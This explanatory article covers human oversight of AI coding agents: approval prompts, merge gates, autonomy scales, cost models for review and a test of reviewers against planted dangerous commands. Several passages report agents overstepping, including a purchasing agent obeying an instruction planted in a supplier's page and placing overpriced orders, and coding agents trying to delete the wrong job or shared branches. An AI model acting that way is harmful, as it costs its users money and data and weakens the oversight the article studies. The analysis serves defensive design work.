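# Human oversight of AI agents in software delivery and operations

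## How agents work in software delivery, and where people can stop them

Software delivery is the work of taking a change from a request, such as a report that an export button produces an empty file, to code that customers run. Operations keeps that code running. Programmers have long automated the repetitive parts of both, such as running tests or copying files to servers, while people wrote the code and decided what to release. Companies now give much of the writing, and some of the decisions, to AI agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a command line, a code repository or a cloud account. Earlier coding assistants suggested a few lines for a programmer to accept or paste in, whereas an agent can find the right file, change it, run the tests and submit the result. Human oversight of agents is the set of arrangements that let people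 stop, correct or undo that work.

Estimates of how much code agents write depend on what is counted. In *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026), DX, a firm that measures developer productivity, reports that AI wrote an average of 51.9% of code at more than 400 companies in the second quarter of 2026. DX counts code "generated by AI without major human rewrites". The figure comes from developers' own estimates, and DX interprets it as the share of coding work they delegate, not as a count of lines. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The news outlet Infobae noted in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) that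 Anthropic did not define "contribution" or disclose how much of the code reaches customers without human edits. Neither figure shows how much code went into use without a person looking at it, which matters more for oversight than who wrote it.

### From ticket to production

Suppose a customer reports the empty export file and a developer assigns the ticket, the written record of the request, to an agent. GitHub, the code-hosting company, documents the controls around its Copilot cloud agent, which illustrate the path a change takes to the shared code. These are GitHub's own defaults, and other agents have different settings. GitHub does not report how often each control catches a bad change.

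The first chance to stop the agent comes before it starts. Only users with write access to the repository, which holds a project's code and its history, can start Copilot on a task. GitHub never passes on comments from anyone else, because an agent receives its instructions as text and can mistake a stranger's text for an instruction. An attacker might also hide a command in a comment so that the web page does not display it (prompt injection), so GitHub filters out hidden text before the agent receives the comment. Users can also set up automations, which start the agent on a schedule or when some event occurs. No person starts each of these tasks, so the human decision comes earlier, when someone creates the automation and chooses which tools it may use.

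Once it has the ticket, the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands, usually many times. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Each user instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it, according to a model that classified the decisions from transcripts. The study excluded work that ran without a user present, so people's share of decisions across all agent work is probably lower.

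During this stage, GitHub's command-line agent shows an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse one proposed action, and waits for a person to answer. This wait puts a human in the loop. The cloud agent runs on a temporary machine behind a firewall, which should block any attempt to send source code to an unknown address, whatever the agent or its user intended. This restriction is an enforced limit. A developer can also watch the session as it runs and interrupt it, which engineers call having a human on the loop.

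Copilot can write its edits only to a single branch, a line of work separate from the shared code. From there it opens a pull request, a set of proposed changes that others can check before they join the shared code. Separate programs then search the new code for security flaws, compare newly added software libraries with a database of malware and serious vulnerabilities, and look for passwords and keys left in the text. A second AI system also reviews the change. Copilot tries to fix any problems found before it completes the pull request, though users can turn off some or all of these checks.

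The project's tests would normally run at this point, but by default GitHub holds them back until a person with write access reviews the code and clicks a button. The scripts that run tests, which GitHub calls workflows, may have access to passwords and other secrets. If an agent altered a workflow, by mistake or because of an injected instruction, the altered version could run with that access. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* asks reviewers to be especially alert to changes in the folder that holds the workflow files.

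The pull request must then pass the merge gate, the set of conditions for joining the shared code, which are usually passing tests and an approval. Copilot cannot approve or merge its own pull request. If the repository requires approvals, the approval of the developer who asked Copilot for the change does not count, so someone else has to approve it. This follows the rule of separation of duties, under which the person who makes a change may not be the only one who approves it. Without this rule, a developer could request a change from an agent and approve it as though a colleague had written it.

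In other projects, agents' code may be merged without human review. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) found that 44% of 268 merged agent pull requests from the more substantial public projects on GitHub had a human reviewer. The sample is small and is weak evidence about private company code, but it does show agents' work entering shared code with no second person involved. The reviewer may also be an agent. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI review tools. In it, 47% said that their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code that those agents wrote.

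After the merge, a team still has to release the repaired export button to production, the running systems that customers or staff depend on. In a staged release, the team sends a small share of traffic to the new version and increases that share only if measurements such as the error rate stay acceptable. Monitoring software can halt the release automatically, and an engineer on call can order a rollback, which restores the previous version. People are mostly on the loop here, because customer requests arrive too quickly for anyone to decide on each one.

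Rolling back a bad release repairs the damage if the change only broke the button again, but it can't restore deleted customer records or retrieve private data sent to the wrong people. The harm from such a mistake depends on its blast radius, which is the number of systems, users or records the action can affect. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) discusses a database incident in which the same access reached both the live data and the data needed to recover it. Jarmak concludes that blast radius follows from what an agent's access lets it do, and that a warning in the agent's instructions doesn't reduce that access.

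Agents that work directly on live systems can bypass most of this route. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of the company's training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. In about two hours, Claude tested settings one by one, isolated the flag that triggered the crashes and confirmed a fix. A command on a live cluster takes effect when the agent runs it, with no pull request in between. The account's permissions, an approval prompt if there is one, and the engineer who is watching can still stop the agent. This general kind of work is growing. Operating software, which includes deploying, configuring and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21% of the sessions in Anthropic's study between October 2025 and April 2026.

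### What an agent can do, what it may do, and who answers for it

People often confuse these questions when they argue about agents. A manager might reason that the new model rarely makes mistakes, so it can merge its own changes, and that the team remains responsible anyway. That reasoning moves from how reliable the model is to what it should be allowed to do, and then to who is responsible for the result.

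The remark about mistakes concerns capability, which people estimate by testing. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another Claude model. A team can't decide from that number alone whether Claude should merge code, because the acceptable failure rate depends on the task. The team might accept one failure in four when Claude works on an internal chart, but reject a far lower rate for changes to its payment system.

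Autonomy is how much an agent may do before a person must decide. People grant it in degrees and for particular kinds of task, so a highly capable agent can have very little of it. In the Anthropic sessions, the agent took about eight actions per turn when users kept most of the decisions about execution, and about 16 when the agent made most of the planning decisions. Written permissions can also differ from those the system enforces. For example, an agent instructed to leave the production database alone can still delete it if the agent's account allows that.

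GitHub marks each change Copilot makes as Copilot's work, names the developer who requested it as co-author and links to the session log. It attributes an automation's changes to the person who created the automation. These records help an investigator trace a change to a person, but they do not establish that the person could have prevented the harm. Someone who set up an automation may never have seen a change it produced months later. Jarmak would assign responsibility only where control exists. On that principle, a company must give reviewers the power to refuse a change before holding them accountable for it.

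### Bainbridge's ironies

The worry about people who carry responsibility without the means to exercise it is much older than AI agents. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about it in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She starts with an engineer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with whatever the engineer could not work out how to automate, which is usually watching the automatic system and taking over, or calling someone more experienced, when it fails.

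Taking over is hard because people learn the skill by doing the work. Someone who used to run a plant by hand but now watches a machine run it may have become an inexperienced operator again. Their knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute because people build that knowledge by acting and seeing the results. The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to learn this, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time to do so. A takeover also usually means that something has gone wrong, so it requires more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

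Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log helps little, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the company installed the computer because it decides faster and on more information than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions as they happen and can judge only whether they seem acceptable. Ironically, the automatic systems that most rarely need a human may require the greatest investment in training one.

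Bainbridge's argument rests on other researchers' studies and on industrial examples, and reviewing code differs from monitoring a chemical process. A reviewer can read a pull request twice, run the code, or leave it until the morning, so the half-hour limit on watching a dial does not directly apply. The parallel is closest in a production incident, when customers are waiting and the engineer on call faces code that an agent wrote and nobody on the team has worked on. Bainbridge's more general point, that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder, also applies to review. A programmer who repairs the export button by hand learns how the export code works, and later uses that knowledge to judge someone else's change to it. Only studies of developers can show whether today's developers are losing skill in this way.

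### Speed, and control that has an effect

Companies delegate to agents largely for speed, and they keep people in the process so that someone can stop a harmful change. These aims conflict on GitHub, where by default a person must click a button before tests run on the Copilot coding agent's work. *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets repository administrators remove this requirement. GitHub acknowledged that the approval helps protect secrets but delays finding out whether the agent's work passes its tests.

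The growing volume of code adds to the pressure on reviewers. DX found that the median pull request grew from 44 to 72 lines between July 2025 and June 2026. In the survey that Kerner reported, 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivery. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude produces it.

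Adding human approval steps does not necessarily add control. The typical session in Anthropic's study has about four turns of roughly ten actions each, so a person who had to approve every action would get about 40 requests, many of them for harmless actions such as opening a file. That person would have little reason to study later requests as carefully as the first, and engineers call the resulting decline in attention "approval fatigue."

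A human review step gives people control if their refusal changes what happens next. Jarmak distinguishes advisory review, where a rejection is recorded but the change can still go ahead, from an effective gate, where a rejection can block the change. A team with three advisory reviewers on every pull request may therefore have less control than a team with one reviewer whose refusal prevents the merge. The reviewer also needs enough information to judge the change. Jarmak describes a reviewer who sees a compact set of changes with passing tests but may be unable to tell whether the tests exercised the relevant behaviour or which of the agent's decisions carried the most risk.

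Enforced limits, such as the rule that confines Copilot to one branch, work whether or not anyone is paying attention. But they do not ensure that a repair is correct. An agent could stay within every limit on its account and still produce an export file that contains another customer's data. Catching that error requires a test that covers it or a person who knows what the file should contain.

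## Deciding how much autonomy to grant

When people cannot check everything an agent does, a company must decide which actions they will check. Most guidance on this decision starts from a scale that runs from a person doing all the work to the machine doing all of it.

### Scales of autonomy

These scales go back to research on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. They recommended adding modest computer assistance and leaving higher-level planning to people, because fully autonomous robots for this work did not exist. Around the middle of their ten-level scale, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At higher levels, it acts first and tells the person afterwards, and at the top it also decides whether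 to tell anyone.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that remains for the agent's user. Applied to the ticket about the empty export file, their levels might look like this:

| Level | User's role | How the repair would go |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The developer plans and makes the repair, asking the agent for help with particular steps. |
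| 2 | Collaborator | The developer and the agent agree a plan and divide the work. The developer can take over the agent's part at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks the developer for knowledge and preferences, such as what the file should contain. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone. It contacts the developer only if it is stuck or before a consequential action, such as a release. |
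| 5 | Observer | The agent repairs and releases the button. The developer can read the logs and use an emergency off-switch. |

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's developers choose its level of autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts their five roles and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five different levels and matches each to a range on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

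An autonomy level describes the arrangement between an agent and its user, and agents at different levels can carry similar risks. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money unaided with one that can do so after a user's approval. A test of unaided performance would rate the second agent as safer, but they point out that the risks are similar if it needs only a simple approval. Their definition of "user" also includes other AI systems, so an agent at level 4 may get its approvals from software.

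One proposed way to measure an agent's level of autonomy is to have it attempt a set of tasks alone, then have a user give it more help in each round until it reaches a pass mark. An agent that passes alone counts as level 5. This procedure measures how much help an agent needs, which is close to measuring its capability. A company can't use it to decide whether an agent that needs no help should still work at level 2.

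### Different levels for different actions

Suppose the agent repairing the export button works in a test environment that has made-up customer data and that a developer can rebuild in minutes. Level 5 might be reasonable there. To find out why the file was empty, the same agent may also need to read the real customer database, where the company might not want it to change any records. Labeling it "a level 4 agent" everywhere would give it too little autonomy in the test environment and too much in the database.

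Raja Parasuraman and colleagues later applied levels of automation separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An agent could then work freely with logs but not with live data. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from what they call agency, which depends on the tools an agent has. A program that runs calculations all day without supervision has high autonomy but little agency, because it can only calculate. They suggest that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run with a given model, set of tools and environment. Adding a tool that can alter a database would then invalidate the certificate.

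*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes setting the level of oversight for each coding task in regulated industries such as banking. The level depends on whether a regulator requires human oversight of the function, how directly the code affects customers, whether the company can undo the change without harming customers, and how sensitive the data is. Any change to a function that regulators treat as strategic, such as credit approval, goes to the strictest tier, where a person approves the agent's approach before it writes any code and later decides whether to deploy the change.

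In the middle tier, the agent writes and tests code by itself and a person approves the deployment. Kang calls this "human-over-the-loop", although the agent does wait for that approval. The tier covers code that customers use directly, and code that supports customer systems indirectly if it involves personal data or makes changes that the company can't reverse. Most other work deploys automatically, with monitoring afterwards. At Kang's imaginary bank, lowering a loan threshold goes to the strictest tier, adding a date filter to the mobile app goes to the middle one, and making a test pipeline retry after a failure needs no approval.

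The written procedure has gaps. Kang says that uncertain cases go to the strictest tier, but the procedure checks for direct customer contact before it checks for uncertainty, so a customer-facing change gets the middle tier even if nobody is sure whether it affects credit approval. More seriously, an internal script that permanently deletes staff payroll records could deploy automatically. The deletion is irreversible and involves personal data, but the procedure checks for those properties only in code with some connection to customers. Deploying such a script automatically contradicts Kang's description of the automatic tier as being for tasks that are low-risk in every respect. A company using the scheme would need an extra rule, such as requiring a person's approval for any permanent deletion.

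Kang estimates that graduated oversight would preserve 84–97% of the speed of ungoverned agents. Kang has no data from a company using the scheme and instead multiplies assumed shares of work by assumed speeds. In the central case, 70% of tasks are in the automatic tier and run at 98% of full speed, 20% are in the middle tier at 85%, and 10% are in the strictest tier at 55%, which gives 91% overall. The result depends heavily on the assumption that most tasks need no human decision, so a bank whose agents worked mainly on lending software would lose far more speed.

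### Weighing reviews against harm

Sorting tasks into tiers doesn't settle where one tier should end and the next begin. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) treats this as a question of cost, starting with an invented example of a purchasing agent that can order supplies worth up to 50,000 rupees at a time. One supplier's catalogue page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows it and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page would have made one bad order.

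Their formula for the expected cost of each action is:

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + ba)

Here a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, from 0 to 1, c is the cost of one review, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and b describes how far errors spread. The first part of the formula is the cost of reviewing. The second is the cost of harm, which grows faster than a because an error can pass through more unreviewed actions before anyone notices it.

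The cheapest value of a is the point where reviewing slightly more or slightly less makes no difference to the cost. Multiplying out the second part gives ha + hba², and the rate at which the total changes with a is then:

dT/da = −c + h + 2hba

Setting this to zero gives:

a* = (c − h) / (2hb)

This is a minimum as long as h and b are positive, because the rate of change then rises with a. A share must lie between 0 and 1, so a negative answer means the company should review everything, and an answer above 1 means it should review nothing.

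Suppose b is 1.5. If a review costs $1 and the expected harm is 30 cents, so that h = 0.3c, a* is 0.7 divided by 0.9, or 0.78, and the company would review about 22% of actions. If h is a third of c, a* falls to 0.67 and the company would review a third of actions. Darapaneni and colleagues report 0.78 for harm of "a third" of the review cost, but that result requires h = 0.3c. At h = 0.8c, the company would leave only 8% of actions unreviewed, and once h reaches c, it would review everything. If h is a quarter of c or less, the company would review nothing under the formula.

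With h = 0.3c, the exact share matters little, because the best mix costs 0.73c per action and reviewing nothing costs 0.75c. A wrong estimate of h can make a much larger difference. If the true harm is 0.6c, a company that leaves 78% of actions unreviewed incurs a cost of 1.23c per action, when reviewing every action would have cost c. Darapaneni and colleagues describe the model as conceptual and say that its parameters "are not estimated anywhere". The model can be used to identify which quantities matter, but nobody has the measurements to set a real agent's permissions with it.

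They also conclude that a company needs to set autonomy separately for each class of action, because h and b differ between classes. Reading a log file and deleting a customer record, for example, would each have their own a*. The law may require a person's involvement in some actions whatever the cost. Reviewers' time also limits the choice. If agents take 1,000 actions a day and the staff can review 400, at least 60% go unreviewed. The company must then hire reviewers, give the agents less work or accept the extra harm.

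### Reviewers who miss things

T(a) assumes that a review removes all the harm from an action. Real reviewers miss things, and a review by an imperfect reviewer is worth its cost only if:

q × p × L > c

Reviewing an action prevents an average loss of p × q × L, where p is the chance that the action is dangerous, q is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer catches, and L is the loss if a dangerous action goes ahead. As an invented example, suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous, each dangerous action would cost $5,000, and a review costs $1. A perfect reviewer prevents an average loss of $5 per action, well above the cost of the review. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous actions, a rate from research on approval prompts, prevents only $0.68, so the company loses an average of 32 cents per review. To break even, the reviewer would have to catch 20%.

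The same correction changes the best value of a, the share of actions left unreviewed. If reviewers catch only a share q of the harm, each reviewed action still carries expected harm of (1 − q)h, and the optimum becomes (c − qh) / (2hb). With h = 0.8c, b = 1.5 and reviewers who catch 13.6% of the harm, the optimum rises from 8% to 37%. If h is instead 0.3c, the optimum is to review nothing.

This shows only that the company's reviews are poor value. It is not evidence that the agent has earned more freedom, because the agent is exactly as dangerous as before. Both formulas leave out some better options. The company could raise q by showing reviewers more about each action. It could also keep a reliable backup that cuts the loss from $5,000 to $500, which would reduce the expected loss from $5 to 50 cents on every action, reviewed or not. If the action earns the company less than the $5 it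 is expected to lose, the company should not let the agent take it.

### What the formulas leave out

An average loss of $5 per action can also come from one action in a million that costs $5 million. The formulas give the same result for one action in 1,000 that costs $5,000. A large company might absorb several $5,000 losses a year, but a single $5 million loss could put a small company out of business. A team facing that risk would have good reason to spend more than $5 per action to prevent the loss, or to remove the agent's ability to cause it.

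The probability p is usually unknown, and rare dangers are the hardest to measure. In Kang's scheme, a type of task can move to a less strict tier after 20 consecutive clean deployments, if reviewers have rejected fewer than 5% of the changes, monitoring has found no anomalies, and the compliance team agrees. Twenty clean deployments are weak evidence about serious failures. An agent that failed in one deployment out of 1,000 would complete 20 clean deployments 98% of the time. At 95% confidence, 20 successes rule out only failure rates above about 14%, and ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 successes in a row. Even then, the result applies only if later work resembles the earlier work, and an attacker can suddenly raise p by planting an instruction in a web page the agent reads.

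Companies can partly base this decision on their existing records. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, also weigh the cost of human decisions against a penalty for an agent's errors. They hand a decision to a person if the records contain few similar cases, if the next step varied a lot in the past, or if a large sum is involved. They applied this to 251,734 purchasing cases from a multinational company. When they required 50 precedents, 1.7% of next-step decisions had too few, and when they required 1,000, 12.5% did. Their simulated agent chose the most common next step, and they counted it as correct if it matched what had happened in the records. The method can therefore show where a company has little experience, but it can't estimate the damage from a wrong step.

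Human correction can also make an agent look better than it is. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this "masking". In one worked example, an agent gets 67% of its tasks right and a reviewer catches 70% of its errors, so 90% of the finished work is correct. A manager who sees only the finished work might conclude that the agent is ready to work alone, but removing the reviewer would raise the share of errors from 10% to 33%. Azevedo's results are mathematical and simulated, but teams can easily take a precaution before widening an agent's permissions by recording how often its work is right before anyone corrects it.

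L also depends on whose losses the company counts. If an agent exposes a customer's records, the customer may bear most of the harm. If only $500 of the $5,000 loss fell on the company, it would value even a perfect reviewer at 50 cents per action. It would then decline to pay a dollar for a review that is worth $5 when everyone's losses are counted. Darapaneni and colleagues point to legal liability and regulation as the usual remedies, but add that liability works only if someone can trace the harm to its causes. In their purchasing example, these include the supplier's page, the agent's model, its permissions and the gap between reviews.

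### How users grant autonomy in practice

Users rarely calculate how much autonomy to grant. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, which asks for approval of each action unless users turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users approving less and watching more, and so moving from being in the loop to being on it.

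Anthropic notes other possible explanations, including that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new users approve each action partly because that is the default setting. The data on experience also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have trusted agents more from the start. The rise from 20% to 40% may therefore partly reflect which users stayed rather than changes in individual users.

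The rise in interruptions doesn't show that these users caught dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone. Some corrections may have prevented damage, but Anthropic did not measure how much. Experienced users also let about 91% of turns run without interruption, and it's unclear from the study whether they were watching those turns.

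Experience can still be a reasonable basis for trust. A typical session has roughly 40 actions, so someone with 750 sessions has seen about 30,000. If none did visible harm, that person can be fairly confident that fewer than one in 10,000 actions of the same kind would do such harm. But this record is weak evidence about damage that would go unnoticed, such as a subtle security flaw, or about the first time the agent touches a production database. The danger is that users will keep approving actions automatically when they move to a different kind of work. Anthropic did not report whether users turned automatic approval off when the stakes rose.

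Anthropic also sampled 998,481 individual tool calls, such as running a command or sending a message, from customers who build their own agents on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls for the simplest goals but only 67% of those for complex ones, perhaps because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Only 0.8% of all calls, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true rates of human involvement are probably lower. But some customers may have reviewed the work later, where Anthropic could not see it.

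### Whether models could be given more autonomy

Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Part of the evidence is the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long it works before it stops. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic infers that improved capability was not the only cause. But the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The trend describes a very small share of use, and a turn may be long because the task is difficult, the computer is slow or the agent is repeating steps without making progress.

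Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks, as judged by Claude itself, doubled from August to December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Less intervention can therefore accompany better results. But these figures don't show that any capability was going unused, because the models were improving over the same months and people may have stepped in less as the need declined.

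Anthropic's third comparison is with a test by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the figures are not directly comparable, since five hours is how long a person would need and 42 minutes is how long Claude ran. METR's test also had no real-world consequences, and a 50% success rate doesn't show which tasks an agent should do unsupervised.

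The claim is most plausible for work that is easy to test and undo, and Anthropic says that software is unusually well suited to this kind of supervision. An agent that runs tests in an isolated copy of the code probably doesn't need a person to approve each command. For production systems, the study has no data on the losses that people's approvals and corrections prevented, and a company would need to know this before removing those checks. Claude rated the risk of actions in the sample on a scale from 1 to 10, and deploying fixes to live web applications was among the riskier groups, with an average score of 3.6.

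Anthropic argues to policymakers that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". The same gap weakens this advice, because the study did not compare the harm that occurred with and without approval. Anthropic also sells the agents that such rules would slow down. A company could make the comparison on a small scale by randomly assigning similar, reversible tasks to agents that wait for approval and agents that don't, then counting the errors in each group before anyone repairs them.

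## Approval before each action, by a person or by an automated check

Whether requiring a person to approve each action prevents harm depends on what that person can tell from the request and how carefully they read it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which most of 1,053 people approved a dangerous command. Anthropic used the results to justify moving most of these decisions from people to an automated check, a second AI model that allows or blocks the agent's actions.

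### What an approval prompt asks

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent can read files freely but must ask before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Suppose the agent repairing the empty export file proposes deleting old exports before it tests the fix. It learned their location from an earlier command and refers to it by a variable, a named placeholder that the computer fills in when a command runs. The developer sees a command to delete everything in `$EXPORT_DIR`, followed by a choice of answers.

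If the developer says yes, the command runs with whatever access the agent has. If the developer says no, the command doesn't run, and the agent has to find another way or wait for new instructions. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* also describes the answer "Yes, and don't ask again", and recent versions let the developer say yes and pass later decisions to the automated check.

The developer can't judge the command from its text alone, because they also need to know which folder `$EXPORT_DIR` stands for, whether anyone else uses it, whether a backup exists, and whether the repair requires deleting anything. Similarly, `git reset --hard` discards edits that the developer has not saved to the project's history, so it may do nothing or destroy a day's work. Other commands look more dangerous than they are. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) gives the example of forcibly deleting a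 folder of downloaded libraries, which can be downloaded again.

A person can read every word of an approval prompt and still miss a mistake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, includes examples adapted from the company's incident log. In one, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The deletion command would have looked normal in a prompt, and the user could have caught the error only by checking whose job it was. In another, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches, and it tried to delete branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Both agents were trying to do what the user wanted, so neither action showed signs of hostile intent.

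### What people approve and what they reject

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. In March, it reported 93%. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex, and some avoid them altogether by changing their settings.

The 97% figure by itself is weak evidence of carelessness. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9%. The contrast with plans is more informative, because it shows users will refuse a proposal they object to. But a developer may reject a plan just because another approach would be tidier, so the 39% doesn't measure how often people catch danger.

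Still, it is probably better to ask a developer to approve a plan than to approve each action. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads the code and writes a plan, and Claude Code normally blocks edits until the developer approves it. The developer can send the plan back with comments or edit it directly. For the export button, the plan might be to find where the program writes the file, correct the query that fetches the data, delete the old exports and add a test. A developer who knows that the finance team still uses the old exports can object to that step without working out what `$EXPORT_DIR` means.

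Changing course also takes little work at this point, because the agent hasn't built anything yet. A plan shows how the steps fit together, too. Turan points out that reading a secret, writing it to a public file and pushing that file can each seem safe even when the sequence is not. Someone who answers prompts one by one may never notice how those actions combine.

An agent's plan leaves out the exact commands, and the agent may depart from it when something unexpected happens. Plan approval is therefore best at catching a wrong goal or a bad approach, and another control has to catch bad commands. After approving a plan, the developer chooses whether to approve each edit or leave that to the automated check.

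### The experiment with planted commands

Anthropic hired its 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with the automated check's decisions on the same commands.

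The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that the check allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

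The testers refused only about 5% of the commands that the check missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

Approval fatigue explains only part of the result. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 95% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the planted prompt at random, so some of the increase may reflect differences between the testers who got that far and those who did not. A company that only reduced the number of prompts might still see its developers approve most of the dangerous commands.

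With this many testers, chance would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The bigger uncertainty is whether the testers behaved as developers do at work. They had no code or data of their own to lose, and they may have assumed that nothing in a study environment could do real harm. An engineer who recognises the name of the company's billing database has more reason to stop a dangerous command and knows more about what it could damage. But people may take more care than usual when they know they are being evaluated, and a clearly dangerous command should be easier to spot than a subtle one. The net effect is hard to judge, so a company should not assume that its own developers catch 13.6%.

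Anthropic also sells the product it was testing, and the comparison may have favoured the check. The planted commands may have had little to do with the testers' tasks, which would make them easier to catch for a model that compares each action with the user's request. The 89% result also doesn't account for false alarms. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so judging the check also requires knowing how often it blocks harmless work. The study used only obviously dangerous commands, so it does not show how people or the check would handle a command that is dangerous for a reason only the team would know.

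Companies can run a version of this test on their own staff. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend planting known-bad requests among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. They also suggest comparing decisions made under the normal workload with decisions made with enough time. A large gap would suggest that the workload is the problem, while a small gap would suggest that reviewers lack information or skill. They also recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when requests exceed it, slowing the agents down, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers.

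### Oversight as a limited capacity

Turan's model shows how a company could make its agents less safe by asking people to review more. A guard, which is a program that screens an agent's actions, gives each of 125 actions a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a person. The reviewer starts out perfect and gets worse after a certain number of reviews, C:

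r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far, and r is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, half at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Danger gets through in two ways. Either the guard lets a dangerous action run, or a tired reviewer approves it. Sending more actions to the reviewer reduces the guard's misses, but each harmless action sent also uses up attention that a later, dangerous one may need. Turan simulated this trade-off for three values of C:

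| Reviews before attention falls (C) | Safest share to send to a person | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if a person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan says the pattern follows from the assumed decline in attention, not from measurements of people. Anthropic's experiment supports the idea of a decline, but its testers started at about 17%, while Turan's reviewer starts at 100%. Turan accepts that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, so the true losses would be higher than the table shows.

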